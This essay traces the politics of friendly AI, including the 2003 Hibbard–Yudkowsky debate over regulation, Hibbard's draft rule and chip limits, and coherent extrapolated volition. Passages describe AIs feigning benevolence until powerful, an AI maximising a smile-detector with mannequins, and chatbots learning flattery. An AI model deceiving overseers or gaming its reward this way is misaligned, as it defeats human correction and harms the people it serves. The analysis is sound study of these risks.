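# Arguing for friendly AI to the general public, and whether it must first be shown to be possible

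## What friendly AI means and what a political case for it must show

Friendly AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that is more capable than humans and reliably acts for their good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, brought the term into use around 2001. Its advocates have argued ever since about how to achieve it, including the political question of when to seek public support. Some want to win over the general public early, while others think nobody should ask for public support until researchers have shown that friendly AI is possible.

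Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000, a small nonprofit whose stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison known for software that displays scientific data, began publishing on the same problem in 2001. The two men fell out over politics and theory in 2003, and much of the later debate is over the same disagreements.

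### The terms

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however much more advanced they become. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because the AI would outgrow it. He wanted the AI to be friendly because of what it wants, not because rules restrain some other desire.

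*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defines friendly AI more briefly as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. It illustrates this stability with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI that wants the good of people should likewise decline to rewrite itself into one that does not, provided it can predict what the rewrite would do. An AI that lacks such motives is "unfriendly" whatever its makers intended. It can be dangerous without hating anyone, since an AI that is indifferent to people and has some other goal may have a use for the energy and materials that keep them alive.

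The emphasis on self-improvement comes from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) makes the same argument and adds a second reason to expect rapid progress. If computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves hard to write, there will be plenty of cheap hardware by the time a program works, and its owners could run huge numbers of copies at far more than human speed. How fast an intelligence explosion would go is uncertain. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects: each gain makes the next easier to find, but the easiest gains come first. The speed matters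 for politics because a slow explosion would leave people time to notice a bad design and correct it.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but public figures use the word inconsistently. The October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it. The statement concerned AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, sets a lower bar. It covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so, which might include systems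 already on sale. In the same week, President Trump told the United Nations that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Pollsters therefore cannot assume that respondents understand "superintelligence" in its technical sense.

Most of what people used to call friendly AI research is now called alignment, the technical work of making an AI pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. But an AI could be aligned with its owner and still be unfriendly to the public. Hibbard imagined an "Omniscience AI" that has a detailed model of human society and the goal of maximizing its owner's profits. Such a system could do exactly what its owner asked and end up controlling everyone else.

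### Two different messages

Advocates in this field have put two messages to the public, and it is easy to run them together.

The danger case is the argument that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and that governments should restrain it. A voter might hear, "Companies are racing to build machines smarter than any of us, and nobody knows how to control them. We have to stop them before it is too late."

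The case for friendly AI is that a safe superintelligence is possible, is worth having, and deserves support. A voter might hear it put this way: "Scientists can build a machine that is smarter than any of us and cares about people. It could cure our diseases and end the threat of nuclear war. We should pay for that work and make sure this kind of machine is built first."

Many people accept the first message and reject the second. Sanders made the danger case almost in its pure form when he asked whether anyone wants a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control," in an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). His bill would pause work on the most advanced current systems until a new agency writes safety rules, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. A pause makes sense if rules can make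 a technology safe, while a permanent ban makes sense if they cannot, or if the potential benefits don't justify the risk. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, seems to think the risk isn't justified. He wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea of friendly AI, has reached a similar conclusion by a different route. By April 2022, he no longer expected anyone to build friendly AI in time. In a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard," a line that Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

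It is harder to support friendly AI while seeing no special danger in superintelligence. Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Someone who sees no special danger has no reason to prefer a friendly AI to any other kind, or to support the extra work of building one. The case for friendly AI therefore depends on at least some of the case that AI is dangerous, and its advocates have to persuade people to fear most kinds of superintelligence while hoping for one. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty in 2001, when he expected public disapproval of AI in general to hamper awareness of friendly AI, which people would tar "with the same brush."

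### Four claims inside the friendly AI case

The friendly AI case is really four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- People can build such an AI.
- Someone can tell it apart from an unsafe one.
- People would want it.
- Its builders can finish before anyone finishes an unsafe one.

The claim that people can build friendly AI needs engineering evidence. Voters can fund the research, but they can't decide whether it succeeds. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, contrasted civil engineers with alchemists. An engineer picks a design that she understands well enough to show that the bridge will carry thirty tons, with a margin. An alchemist expects gold but cannot explain why his sequence of reagents should turn lead into gold and not gold into lead. By that standard, a run of good behavior is weak evidence unless somebody can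 also explain what produces it. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, not about whether it will succeed. For example, nobody can prove that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will beat Garry Kasparov, but a programmer can inspect it and see that it searches for winning positions. Deep Blue is a somewhat favorable example, because its programmers wrote its search procedure themselves, whereas developers now train large models on data and write no such goal into them.

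Telling a friendly AI from an unfriendly one is a separate problem, because an unfriendly one has a motive to look friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they were powerful, since people would otherwise destroy them. If so, an examiner can learn little from an AI passing a behavioral test, and the evidence has to come from inside the system or from tests it cannot recognize as tests. Outsiders also have to be able to check whether an AI is friendly. In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that a legislature could write a law that a court could verify and that would also guarantee friendliness. He compared it to a law requiring modular code, under which programmers who do not understand the idea would write code that only looks modular.

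Wei Dai (2025), revisiting the institute's old plan in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, argued that the builders can't simply check their own work either. Cryptographers have published security proofs for widely used systems, and even with the whole field free to look for holes, it took years for someone to find that an assumption in the proof was wrong. Dai saw little hope that a small, secretive team would do better on a harder problem. One reader replied that experts still build systems that are probably quite secure, with guarantees that hold under stated conditions. Legislators could decide how much proof to demand and who examines it, but that would not make the examination reliable.

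Of the four claims, a vote could settle only the claim that people would want a friendly AI, at least if voters knew what they were choosing. Some minimal agreement is easy to find. Yudkowsky observed in 2001 that if 95% of the world's population think it bad for an AI to wipe out the human species, its designers have at least one definite target. People agree on much less beyond that, and he conceded that twenty futurists would give twenty different accounts of friendly behavior. He guessed that the outcome would be a "Sysop," a single AI that serves as the operating system of the solar system, offers everyone an equal share of it, and steps in when one person tries to harm another. He added that it was not the programmers' place to decide whether this should happen. A voter who would welcome a cure for cancer might well refuse the Sysop, so a poll on "safe AI that benefits everyone" is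 poor evidence of consent to any particular version.

Hibbard (2001) predicted in *Super-intelligent Machines* that democratic societies would never agree to ban intelligent machines, because the prospect of wealth without work is too tempting. He thought that once people understood the issues, they would approve rules requiring such machines to love all humans, much as they like safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He did not base these predictions on a survey. There is also a limit to what even an informed vote could authorize, which Muehlhauser and Bostrom illustrate with the ancient Greeks. If the Greeks had fixed their own values in a machine that then ran the world, those values would have included slavery.

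The last claim, about a race, requires estimates of how long it would take to build a friendly AI and an unfriendly one. In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful, predicting that friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one. He deduced this from his own theory, with no project to measure. He also recognized that cheaper computing makes AI easier to build without making friendliness any easier, and that with enough computing power, a project that skipped the safety work would win. He wrote that humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not a hundred. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected that national rivalry would also favor speed over safety.

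Voting can affect the outcome here, because a government can fund careful projects and slow the others. But a government's reach is limited. Yudkowsky expected a ban to give the lead to whichever countries or factions ignored it, and he thought they were the least likely to care about friendliness. An international agreement would answer that objection only if it held.

### Three answers on order

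People who accept all four claims, or hope to, still disagree about what to do first.

People who put feasibility first mainly fear false confidence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly if people are aware that they don't know, but that the "mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly" is the path to catastrophe. A campaign that succeeds before the theory exists would spread that belief through a whole country. Voters would want friendly AI, companies would offer whatever sounded right, and nobody could check whether it was friendly. Yudkowsky also feared that legislatures would choose the rules that are easiest to understand and enforce, such as unbreakable versions of Isaac Asimov's Laws, the fictional commands that forbid robots to harm people. He considered such rules unworkable, and a government that made them law would press every project,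 including the best ones, to follow them.

Hibbard gives the strongest reason for persuading the public before proving that friendly AI is possible. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2015), *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he said that since 2001 he had thought the largest risks from AI "political rather than technical." Even with a technical solution, a machine's owners decide whose purposes it serves, and they may choose profit or power if the public has no say. Regulation could stop them, but Hibbard expected the regulated companies to overload it with detail, using large numbers of lawyers and eventually the AI systems themselves. He pointed to American banking law, where the main act of 1933 ran to 37 pages and that of 2010 to 848. The best protection he could find was a public that understands the issue and defends its own interests, as happened with automobile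 safety. On this view, a proof of feasibility that arrives before such a public exists would benefit whoever owns the computers.

The case for pursuing technical research and public outreach together is that each needs the other. Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed outreach to researchers, philanthropists and the public alongside technical research because it attracts the money and people the research needs. Without public support, a theory of friendliness may go unfunded, and companies in a hurry can ignore it. The public also needs the theory, since otherwise worried people can demand a halt but have no safe design to ask for. Outreach of this kind can help before it wins over a majority. Yudkowsky made that point in 2001 about what he called selective support, which means picking the technology one prefers and trying to speed it up. He argued that a ban has no effect until it has enough political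 power behind it, while each new supporter of friendly AI research helps from the start.

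## Hibbard and Yudkowsky in 2003 on politics and theory

On May 9, 2003, Bill Hibbard posted a critique of the Singularity Institute's plans for friendly AI to two mailing lists on advanced AI, AGI and SL4. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other subscribers replied, and the argument lasted until the end of the month. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had disagreed since at least the previous December, when Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's use of the word "machine" for something millions of times smarter than a human. In May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to write an enforceable regulation. Hibbard wrote one, and Yudkowsky pointed out a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged.

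### What Yudkowsky had written about Congress

Hibbard's main target was a short passage on regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*, the long paper in which Yudkowsky had set out his theory two years earlier. (The passage is section 4.2.1 in the version Hibbard read and 6.2.1 in the version MIRI later published.) Yudkowsky predicted that any AI rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable." He expected legislators to mistake the features that keep an AI friendly for loopholes. For example, an AI that can examine and rewrite its own goals can correct its programmers' mistakes, but a legislator who imagines an AI fighting its constraints would want to remove that ability.

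He did not want a board of eminent scientists either. He wrote that such a board could do some good without understanding friendly AI as well as the best researchers do, but only if at least one of the leading projects understood it even less than the board. That good would also have to outweigh the trouble the board would cause every other project. He opposed making even his own theory official, because he expected to improve it and thought politics would get in the way.

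He relied instead on talent. He thought that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers," and that they were the most likely to get friendliness right. Informal pressure from colleagues who understood the theory might also help them.

Yudkowsky recognized elsewhere in the same paper that this works only as long as talent matters more than funding. If funding came to matter much more than the researchers' intelligence, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory of friendliness. Hibbard's critique amounts to predicting that funding would matter more.

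### Hibbard's case for a public movement

Hibbard thought of an AI as a reinforcement learner, a program that tries different actions and comes to prefer those that earn a high score. Its values are whatever the score measures, so whoever defines the score decides what the AI will try to do. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that researchers would not define the score, because the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organizations, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks.

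He accepted that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But whether a researcher publishes an idea, sells it, or develops it for an employer, a wealthy organization gets hold of it. A government might also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. Corporations would then give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power.

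Hibbard proposed a strong public movement to push elected governments to regulate these organizations, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He did not claim this would certainly work. When Yudkowsky remarked that history also shows the danger of trusting governments, Hibbard replied "Absolutely," and added that without a political movement unsafe AI was "a sure thing."

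Hibbard's theoretical objections also had a political purpose. The institute's guidelines called for an AI that would learn its own highest goal, and described how it should do so in words such as "valid," "good" and "mistaken," which Hibbard complained nobody had rigorously defined. The institute's definition of friendliness also required the AI to know most humans well enough to separate what they all share from what belongs to each personality. Only a superintelligence could do that, and until one existed, the programmers would choose what the AI learned to value. A company could therefore claim to follow the guidelines while defining the words however it liked.

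Yudkowsky granted that the theory was incomplete and said he found this alarming. A finished theory would have to describe friendliness entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI receives, and computations it knows how to perform. But he had never meant the guidelines to force anybody to do anything. He wrote that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation.

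### "There is nothing to fight over"

That sentence comes from Yudkowsky's first reply, which has the subject line *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky (2003) argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the danger is somebody doing it by accident. If a company tells its AI to maximize profits without understanding how to make an AI pursue a goal reliably, the AI will do something else, with fatal results for the company and everyone else. He therefore described people who fight over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide."

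Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who could give an AI any set of values could give it values that represent the whole species. He thought it was much easier to think of a fair procedure than to build an AI that follows one. He wanted an AI that could improve morally as people do, since later generations might consider the people of 2003 barbarians. He developed this idea in 2004 as "coherent extrapolated volition." He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of such work would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power.

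The claim about ability is plausible, since engineers who can make an AI pursue any goal they like can give it a fair one. But it doesn't follow that they will. People have mastered many difficult subjects and then worked for whoever paid them, and Hibbard had already argued that the researchers wouldn't be the ones deciding. Yudkowsky answered that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price," but this resolves the objection only in his own case.

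Yudkowsky also thought Hibbard's politics came from a different picture of AI. He listed six assumptions behind it and rejected them all. Hibbard answered the list on May 11.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term." Understanding the long-term effects of one's behavior is a key part of intelligence. |
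| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but nobody has managed to keep important algorithms secret for long. |
| No AI improves itself rapidly, so there is no "first" AI, and everyone's AI gets better at about the same rate. | He didn't know where this came from. His book discusses how AIs will evolve and how people should train young ones. |
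| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect government workers to do this for nuclear power. It will not be simple, but AI will be unsafe without it. |
| Officials can understand the features of an AI that matter to society, and the public has more to gain by controlling them than it loses by overruling more competent builders. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

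Hibbard disowned several of these assumptions, but his plan does need officials who can judge a design, and it needs time. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the lists, thought speed was the main point of disagreement. Yudkowsky worried about a "hard takeoff," an intelligence explosion so fast that one AI decides the outcome before anyone can react. Hibbard agreed on May 26 that intelligence would eventually increase very quickly. But he thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that the rapid increase would come years or decades after them, because machines would have to learn from experience as children do. He expected that in the meantime the public, which already knew about dangerous AI from science fiction, would get frightened and politicians would respond.

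Each man nearly conceded the other's conclusion. Hibbard wrote that if the takeoff were too fast for governments to act, there would be no reason to worry about regulation, because it would come too late. Yudkowsky wrote that if AIs could not improve themselves rapidly, and officials could understand what was in dispute, he might dismiss the whole thing as "ordinary politics." Much of their disagreement about democracy was about how fast AI would improve, and neither had much evidence for his forecast.

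### The challenge and the draft rule

Hibbard reached his support for regulation by elimination. He still considered a ban on AI politically unlikely, and he thought it was technically impossible because people could always build outlaw AIs. He thought leaving AI unregulated would be politically impossible once machines became intelligent enough to frighten people, and he put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1. But he thought regulation in 2003 would do more harm than good, because no project was anywhere near real intelligence.

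The same day, Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said every proponent of AI regulation had so far failed: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable." The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard took up the challenge on May 29, after warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

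His rule covered any artifact that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second and that "learns," meaning its responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine's only initial reinforcement value had to be human happiness. Experts in human behavior would train a separate algorithm to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and its output would be the machine's score.

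Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, or a thousand trillion. He wanted a number low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a human, but high enough to exclude ordinary computing. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that performed 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, one twenty-fifth of his threshold. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more computing could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the programs.

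He proposed two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs and enough money to attract talented people who might otherwise work for outlaws. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews of every design. Under the looser version, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors on their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold and set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

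Hibbard proposed to find illegal projects by watching for large computers and expert designers. Police could recruit informers among the designers, since it is hard to build an AI without many people knowing. He noted that few factories make chips, though chips are everywhere. Manufacturers could equip every chip faster than N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000, with a device that would shut the chip down if it was in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could stop open sales of such chips and supply them only to inspected computing centers.

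With M = 1,000, the fastest unrestricted chip could perform 10¹⁵ / 10³ = 10¹² operations per second, so it would take a thousand of them to reach the threshold. With M = 10,000, the limit falls to 10¹¹. Hibbard thought that 10¹² would be plenty for graphics and sound, and it was about where people expected chips to stop getting faster. In 2001 Yudkowsky had estimated a single chip's speed at around 10⁹ operations per second, doubling every couple of years. At that rate a chip would reach Hibbard's limit of 10¹² after ten doublings, in about 2021, and N after twenty, in about 2041.

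Chips reached that point much sooner. Nvidia's specification for its H100, a data-center chip from 2022, lists about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used to train AI. A single H100 is therefore a thousand times over the chip limit and roughly meets the threshold that Hibbard set for a whole machine. The result depends on what counts as an operation, since the H100 is more than ten times slower in the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific simulation. Hibbard's draft did not specify which kind of operation to count, as a law would need to.

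An agency could have revised the number, so this objection does not rule out the plan. Hibbard himself listed some "wild cards" that would upset it, including an AI project reaching human-level intelligence with just 10¹¹ operations per second. Even the stricter of his two chip limits would allow that speed on a single chip. His definition of learning also has a gap. Today's chatbots mostly run with fixed parameters after training, so a company could argue that they do not "learn" while the public uses them.

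### The mannequins

In his reply on May 29, Yudkowsky criticized the goal and ignored the numbers. He said that a drug that causes bliss would satisfy the rule, and that so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins," as Hibbard quoted him the next day. The algorithm recognizes happiness by appearance, so an AI maximizing its score would do best by filling the world with small objects that the algorithm classifies as happy. Real people would only take up material. The AI would seem to work well until it could replace people, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

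Durant Schoon, another subscriber, had raised a milder version two weeks earlier. Schoon (2003) worried that an AI that followed the letter of the law without understanding the reason for it would flood people's brains with happiness drugs. Hibbard answered that drugs give people only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn this.

Hibbard gave much the same answer to the objection about mannequins. He wrote that intelligence consists of having a model of the world and using it to predict the long-term effects of one's behavior. An intelligent AI would discover that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and would try to bring these about. Babies start out valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and grow to love their mothers in a much richer way. Hibbard added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but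 that it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

This answer confuses what the AI knows with what it wants. A very intelligent AI would know that mannequins are not happy people, but it would also know that they get a high score from the algorithm, and it is trying to maximize that score. Long-term planning makes the problem worse, because a mannequin keeps smiling indefinitely and a person doesn't. Hibbard's example of his wife does not help, because he cared about her and not only about the sound of her voice. His rule made the happiness signal the machine's only initial value, so no other value would hold it back.

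Hibbard made a better point in the same message, that Yudkowsky's argument works against any definition of values in terms of things a machine can observe. He wrote that the institute had avoided this problem by leaving its own terms undefined, which gave dishonest builders a loophole. The dilemma is real, because an AI can exploit a law that defines the goal precisely, and its owners can exploit one that leaves it vague. Yudkowsky had no definition that avoided both problems.

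Yudkowsky kept using the example. When Hibbard objected to its appearance in a draft chapter in 2006, Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) agreed that his original proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness." The book's title page lists him as affiliated with MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

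The book also proposes a fix. In simplified notation, let *v*(*t*, *w*) be the value between 0 and 1 that a person at time *t* would give to a possible world *w*. An AI that maximizes *v*(later, *w*) can raise its score by changing the person, perhaps by brain surgery, to like whatever happens. Hibbard's new design maximizes *v*(now, *w*) instead. The AI shows the future world to a simulation of the person today and asks for a rating, and people who do not want the surgery will give a low rating to a future that includes it. The AI then averages everyone's ratings, with extra weight on improving the lowest. It would also have to relearn people's values from time to time, because Hibbard thought that running the world forever on our present values would be a catastrophe.

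None of this was in the 2003 draft, and adding it would have made the law much harder to write and enforce. An inspector can check whether a program recognizes smiles, but to check the later design, she would have to know whether the AI's simulations of everyone are accurate.

### Whether to trust the public

Some subscribers thought the public should have no say. Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra, so Hibbard's faith in them was touching but undeserved. Yudkowsky was more concerned about legislators. On May 29 he wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy." He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that the voters' approval would give it an illusion of infallibility. He offered Hibbard's draft as an example of the fatal mistakes that would result.

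Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. He said he had heard this sort of thing before, from Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In a note he added to his critique, he wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people "always lead to human misery" when they get power.

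Hibbard ended the draft regulation with a section on "the consent of the governed." He wrote that people resist changes that others force on them, and that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe outcome for it should respect people enough to ask for their consent. He also had a practical reason. If an AI grew quickly without immediately eliminating human governments, a frightened public and defensive governments might start a war over it, and secrecy would make that more likely.

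The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Atkins and Yudkowsky argued that voters and legislators are not competent to choose a design, which is true of most people and most technologies. Hibbard argued that people have a right to decide what others do to them, and a person doesn't lose that right by lacking technical skill, just as a patient may refuse an operation she could not perform.

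But patients rely on surgeons who know what the operation will do. If Hibbard's movement had succeeded, the public would have consented to a machine that pursues human happiness, on the advice of an expert who was wrong about what it would do. More public education would not have helped, because the public could have learned only what the experts knew. It is also unclear whether people would accept the repaired version. Hibbard calls it "collectivist and intrusive" in his book, because the AI has to know all humans well enough to predict their opinion of any outcome. He suggested letting people opt out of the surveillance, though anyone who opted out entirely would depend on the compassion of everyone else.

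### How the two positions have held up

Hibbard was right about ownership. Large companies, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop most of the leading AI systems, and the biggest data centers cost more than the $5 billion he named. Yudkowsky's reliance on the brightest researchers looks weaker. Many of them work on the most advanced projects, but they need their employers' computers, and those employers are competing with one another.

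Yudkowsky was right to warn, in his first reply, that the largest computers were dangerous because they might let people "brute-force AI with no real understanding of it." Developers now build AI by training very large networks on huge amounts of data, and they understand only part of how the result works. Hibbard and Yudkowsky treated their theories as rivals, but the wealthy organizations that worried Hibbard are now building the poorly understood AIs that worried Yudkowsky. Regulating these organizations would not by itself help them understand their AIs, and a better understanding would not make them use it for everyone's benefit.

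As Hibbard expected, companies decide how to train their AIs, but they have not simply trained them to maximize profit. In one common method, which is close to his draft rule, developers train a second program to predict which answers people will approve of, and then train the AI to score well with it. Chatbots trained this way have sometimes learned to flatter their users. Flattery is much less extreme than tiny mannequins, but it is the same kind of mistake, because the AI learns to produce signs that people are satisfied.

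For friendly AI campaigners, the draft shows how a political program can fail because its technical content is wrong. Hibbard's inspectors, licenses and chip controls would have made the error worse, because they were meant to ensure that every powerful learning machine in the country had the same flawed goal. Competition between designs would not have helped, because every design had to comply.

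The chip controls, however, did not depend on the happiness rule and have held up better. Chip manufacturing is still concentrated in a few places, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Yudkowsky had asked only for a rule that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, and limiting dangerous projects could do that even if nobody knew how to build a safe AI. Hibbard chose the harder task of writing a safe AI's goals into law. Yudkowsky opposed regulation but suggested a simpler rule, though not very seriously. He told Hibbard that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence."

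## Who decides what is desirable, and when public support matters, 2004 to 2008

After the 2003 dispute with Hibbard, Yudkowsky still had to say what a friendly AI should try to do and who should decide. In May 2004 he proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and act on that, instead of leaving the choice to programmers or voters. Two years later he drafted an account of when a plan for safe AI needs majority support, and he preferred a plan that did not need it.

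### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, began with a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without really helping him. Yudkowsky distinguished Fred's "decision," which is to ask for box A, from his "volition," which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. A friendly AI would act on humanity's volition, which it would have to predict from detailed models of people's minds.

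The AI would alter those models step by step before reading off what people want:

1. It gives each person more knowledge. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
2. It lets each person think faster and for longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find an easier way after another week of thought.
3. It makes each person more like the one they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is to protect other people, when really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his volition.
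4. It lets people develop together, arguing with and influencing one another as they do in real life.
5. It compares the results for different people and different possible futures. The AI acts where they agree, and keeps options open where the answer depends on decisions that humanity has not made yet.
6. It applies the same test to the method. If people would want the AI to ignore some of their desires, or to use another procedure altogether, it changes or replaces itself.

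The AI would do this for everyone alive, about six billion people at the time, and would give the programmers no more weight than anyone else. Yudkowsky considered giving each person an AI that follows their own volition. He rejected this as a starting point because humanity could later switch from a collective system to an individual one, but separate individuals could never jointly revise the rules for how they interact.

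Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI would also consider how predictable a wish is, whether it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person who supposedly has it. It would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

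He gave no formula for combining these factors. This leaves a large political question open, because the weights determine which minorities can block what. Two days after writing the rules, he decided that most of them did not belong in the AI's starting design, because if they were included, humanity might need near-unanimous agreement to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

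### Giving people nothing to fight over

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. If the first superintelligence will carry out its builders' politics, everyone else has a reason to stop them or to build one first. That motive is weaker if all the serious projects would install the same fair procedure, because it then matters much less which of them succeeds first.

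Yudkowsky tested the idea on the least sympathetic builders he could think of, programmers from al-Qaeda. He supposed that they were skilled enough to build a friendly AI and cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. In his scenario, they ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would not listen. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present opinions, imagine a wiser version of himself, and include the whole world in the calculation. The programmers then realize that they should follow the same advice, and Yudkowsky concludes that he should too.

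But in this story each side accepts the procedure because it expects to win. The programmers think everyone would come to accept Islam, and Yudkowsky seems to have expected the opposite. He said he would want them to set up a lot of safeguards before looking at the predicted outcome: "I don't want them to discover that we'll all end up as atheists." People who learn that their deepest beliefs will not survive the extrapolation have a motive to fight over the design again. Yudkowsky asked whether well-meaning, cautious projects would still have anything to fight over, and wrote that he didn't know.

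Under the plan, the AI would calculate whether people would want a particular future, and the public would not decide. Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea as long as people's decisions differ from their volitions, though he expected the AI to give votes more weight as people became wiser. He also didn't think the present generation should have a veto over the result. He pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He was certain that something about the future would horrify us too, however good it was. The one human check he discussed was a "Last Judge," a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He had not decided whether the plan needed one.

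A campaigner would find this hard to present to voters, who would have to support a future they would probably reject if they saw it. They might still approve the procedure, much as people accept a constitution without knowing what laws it will lead to. But the 2004 paper includes no step for voters to approve the procedure.

Yudkowsky recognized the danger of acting on what people would want instead of what they say. Between humans, he wrote, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others must accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He thought a superintelligence was different because it could predict people far more reliably. That may be true once it is running, but before then the public has only the word of the programmers, who are as human as the politician, that the predictions will be accurate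 and that the machine follows the procedure they described.

### How the design would be enforced

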